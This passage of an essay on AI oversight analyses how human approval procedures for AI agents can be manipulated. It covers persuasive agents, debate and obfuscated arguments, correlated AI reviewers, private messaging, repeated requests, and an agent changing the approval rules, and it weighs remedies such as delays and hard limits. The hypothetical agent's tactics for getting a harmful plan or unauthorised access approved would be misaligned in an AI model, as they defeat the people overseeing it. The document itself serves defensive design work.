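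The opponent must also not concede too easily. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI agent answered the persuader's arguments. When that agent gave in, people tended to give in too. An opponent that argues briefly and then concedes could therefore leave an approver worse protected than no opponent.

### Arguments too long to check

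A debate can spare the judge from checking everything. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, and the programmer who wrote the change defends the function by going through it step by step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses, which the judge can look up.

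A dishonest author can defeat this method with an argument that has so many difficult steps that nobody can find the false one. A critic who is sure there is a mistake can still lose because she can't point to it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift the job of finding a flaw from the critic to the author. The author breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the critic only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The author must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find anything wrong, the critic wins. The researchers prove that an honest critic wins on average against a dishonest author without needing much more computing power.

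The method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a plan is safe only if all 100 steps of an argument hold. If every step is certain, the plan is safe. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the plan has only a 37% chance of being safe. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so the method rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. Whoever makes the argument has to find a sturdier one, such as one based on many overlapping tests. This seems right for approvals, since an approver has good reason to refuse a plan whose safety she can't establish.

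### Several approvers

Asking more people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of persuading each of five approvers to accept H, and each would accept S 95% of the time. As before, H is worth 10 to the agent and S is worth 1.

| Rule | Chance that H passes | H's expected value | Chance that S passes | S's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 30% | 3.00 | 95% | 0.95 |
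| Majority of five, independent | 16% | 1.63 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| All five, independent | 0.2% | 0.02 | 77% | 0.77 |
| Majority or all of five, who always answer alike | 30% | 3.00 | 95% | 0.95 |

A majority vote halves H's chance of passing but doesn't change the agent's choice. Requiring unanimity does change it, but also blocks S almost a quarter of the time. If one message sways all five approvers together, having five is no better than having one under either rule. If the agent could win over each approver 60% of the time and they decided independently, a majority vote would be worse than a single approver, because H would pass 68% of the time instead of 60%.

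AI reviewers are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that when copies of one model judge together, their errors have a correlation between 0.66 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that they always err together. Mixing models from different developers didn't make the errors independent. In a simple model where the five approvers sometimes all give the same answer and otherwise answer independently, a correlation of 0.66 raises H's chance under unanimity from 0.2% to about 20%.

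Carro and colleagues found that when human judges voted after a debate without discussing it, the share of correct group decisions rose to 62.5%, from 43.1% before the debate. In a separate condition where judges discussed the debate afterwards, accuracy barely changed. In panels of identical AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Approvers should therefore probably record their votes before they talk to each other.

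An agent gains a further advantage if it can write to each approver separately. In a seven-voter example from *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020), a persuader is certain to win if it can send each voter a private message, but cannot win if it must tell them all the same thing.

Private messages can make a large electorate less reliable than one voter. In an example from *Social Media and Democracy* (2022), option B is better and 55% of voters start with information that favours it. The persuader, who wants A, arranges the messages so that only 57% of those voters receive one that supports B. The rest switch to A, leaving about 31% voting for B. B therefore always loses the vote, although a single voter chosen at random would pick it about three times in ten. To prevent this, each approver should be able to see everything the agent has told the others. Approvers also need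 separate sources of information, because a message they all see may sway them all.

### Delays, repeated requests and expiring approvals

A delay blocks false urgency, gives an approver time to consult other people, and lets the effect of a persuasive conversation fade. How much fades overnight is still unknown. If an agent has raised H's chance from 5% to 30%, the delay would have to undo more than 82% of that increase to bring her chance below 9.5%. A delay helps much less if the agent can keep talking to her while she waits.

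An agent that can keep asking may get a plan approved without being persuasive. If each request independently has a 10% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of n requests is approved is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Requests | Chance of at least one yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If an agent makes 20 independent requests, each with a 10% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is about 88%. To keep that chance at 10%, each request could have only about a 0.5% chance of approval. Real requests are rarely independent. An approver who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again, so 88% may be too high. It may also be too low if repeated requests wear her down or the agent can ask someone else.

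One remedy for repeated requests is to treat a refusal as final unless the facts change, and to show every earlier refusal with any new request. The agent can still try to disguise an old plan as a new one, so someone other than the agent has to decide whether the two are the same.

Approvals that expire give the approver repeated chances to say no. Suppose an agent asks every month for access that it shouldn't have, and each request succeeds 30% of the time. If a yes lasts until someone withdraws it, and nobody does, the agent has access for an average of 9.7 months in the first year. If each yes lasts a month, the average falls to 3.6 months. But monthly renewals can become routine, and they can't undo anything the agent has already done. The approver needs a practical way to manage without the agent, or she may renew its access because refusing would be too disruptive.

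### Influence over the procedure itself

An agent that can't steer the approver may try to steer whoever writes the criteria, appoints the adviser or decides how many people must agree. Suppose all five approvers must say yes to a plan, but any one of them can change that rule to require a single approval. The agent has a 30% chance of getting the rule changed and then a 30% chance of getting H approved. This raises H's chance of passing from 0.2% to 9% and its expected value to 0.90, which is more than the 0.77 for S under unanimity. Changing a procedure should therefore be at least as hard as getting a plan approved under it.

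An approval procedure is also harder for an agent to steer if it is settled before anyone knows which plans it will apply to, and if changes apply only to later requests. This doesn't solve the problem of slow influence, because an agent that has advised a company for years may have shaped the company's ideas about which procedures are sensible.

### Lost advice and extra work

These procedures also block good advice. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, warnings made honest assistants 8.6 percentage points less successful at guiding people to the right decision. The adviser giving the warnings sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two job candidates' strengths for steering. However, not every refusal was a loss, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it something narrower, such as the specific files it needed.

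Silencing the agent altogether would have a larger drawback, because the approver would lose help in correcting her mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who started with the wrong answer gave the right one 75% of the time after a single adviser argued for it. The approver could instead read the neutral description first and then the agent's argument, labelled as the agent's.

Time may be a bigger problem. If a full review takes an hour and fifty requests arrive each day, people will sign nearly all of them without a full review, even if the company requires one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest specifying what an agent may do without asking, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions for review. They also want to separate roles, so that the person who checks the work doesn't benefit from approving it. These measures let a company save its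 strictest procedure for the few requests that matter most, as long as it also limits the combined effect of small permissions.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that an approval procedure may be breaking down when reviewers spend less and less time on each request but approve just as many. They note that tracking this is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that early evidence suggests people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

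### Limits that no approval can lift

Every procedure so far allows H if the right people approve it. A hard limit prevents the agent from doing certain things whatever anyone approves. For example, an agent's account might have no means of deleting backups. Persuading the manager to allow the deletion would then gain the agent nothing, so premise 1, that the rule binds the agent only through the approver's answer, would be false. Some constitutions contain similar limits, such as Germany's, which bars any majority from amending certain principles, including the protection of human dignity.

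A hard limit blocks good exceptions as well as bad ones. If malware has infected a company's backups, for example, the company may want to delete them at once, and its staff will have to do so without the agent. Suppose nine in ten requests of some kind are good, and approvers accept 95% of the good ones and 30% of the harmful ones. Banning all such requests is better than relying on approval only if a harmful request does more than 28.5 times as much damage as a good one does good, since (0.9 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.30) = 28.5. Irreversible disasters can easily exceed that ratio, but most everyday mistakes don't. If the agent prefers harmful requests, fewer than nine in ten will be good, and a ban becomes easier to justify.

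The limit must also be precise enough for software to enforce, such as "never delete a backup." A limit like "never do serious harm" needs a person to decide what counts, and the agent can try to persuade that person. A precise limit will miss harms its authors didn't think of, so approvers still have to judge everything it doesn't cover.

Even a hard limit depends on a kind of approval, because somebody can usually rewrite the software that enforces it. A company could require several people to agree to any change and wait a month before it takes effect. That delay would be a problem in an emergency if only the agent could do the work, so the company would have to keep staff who can do it themselves.
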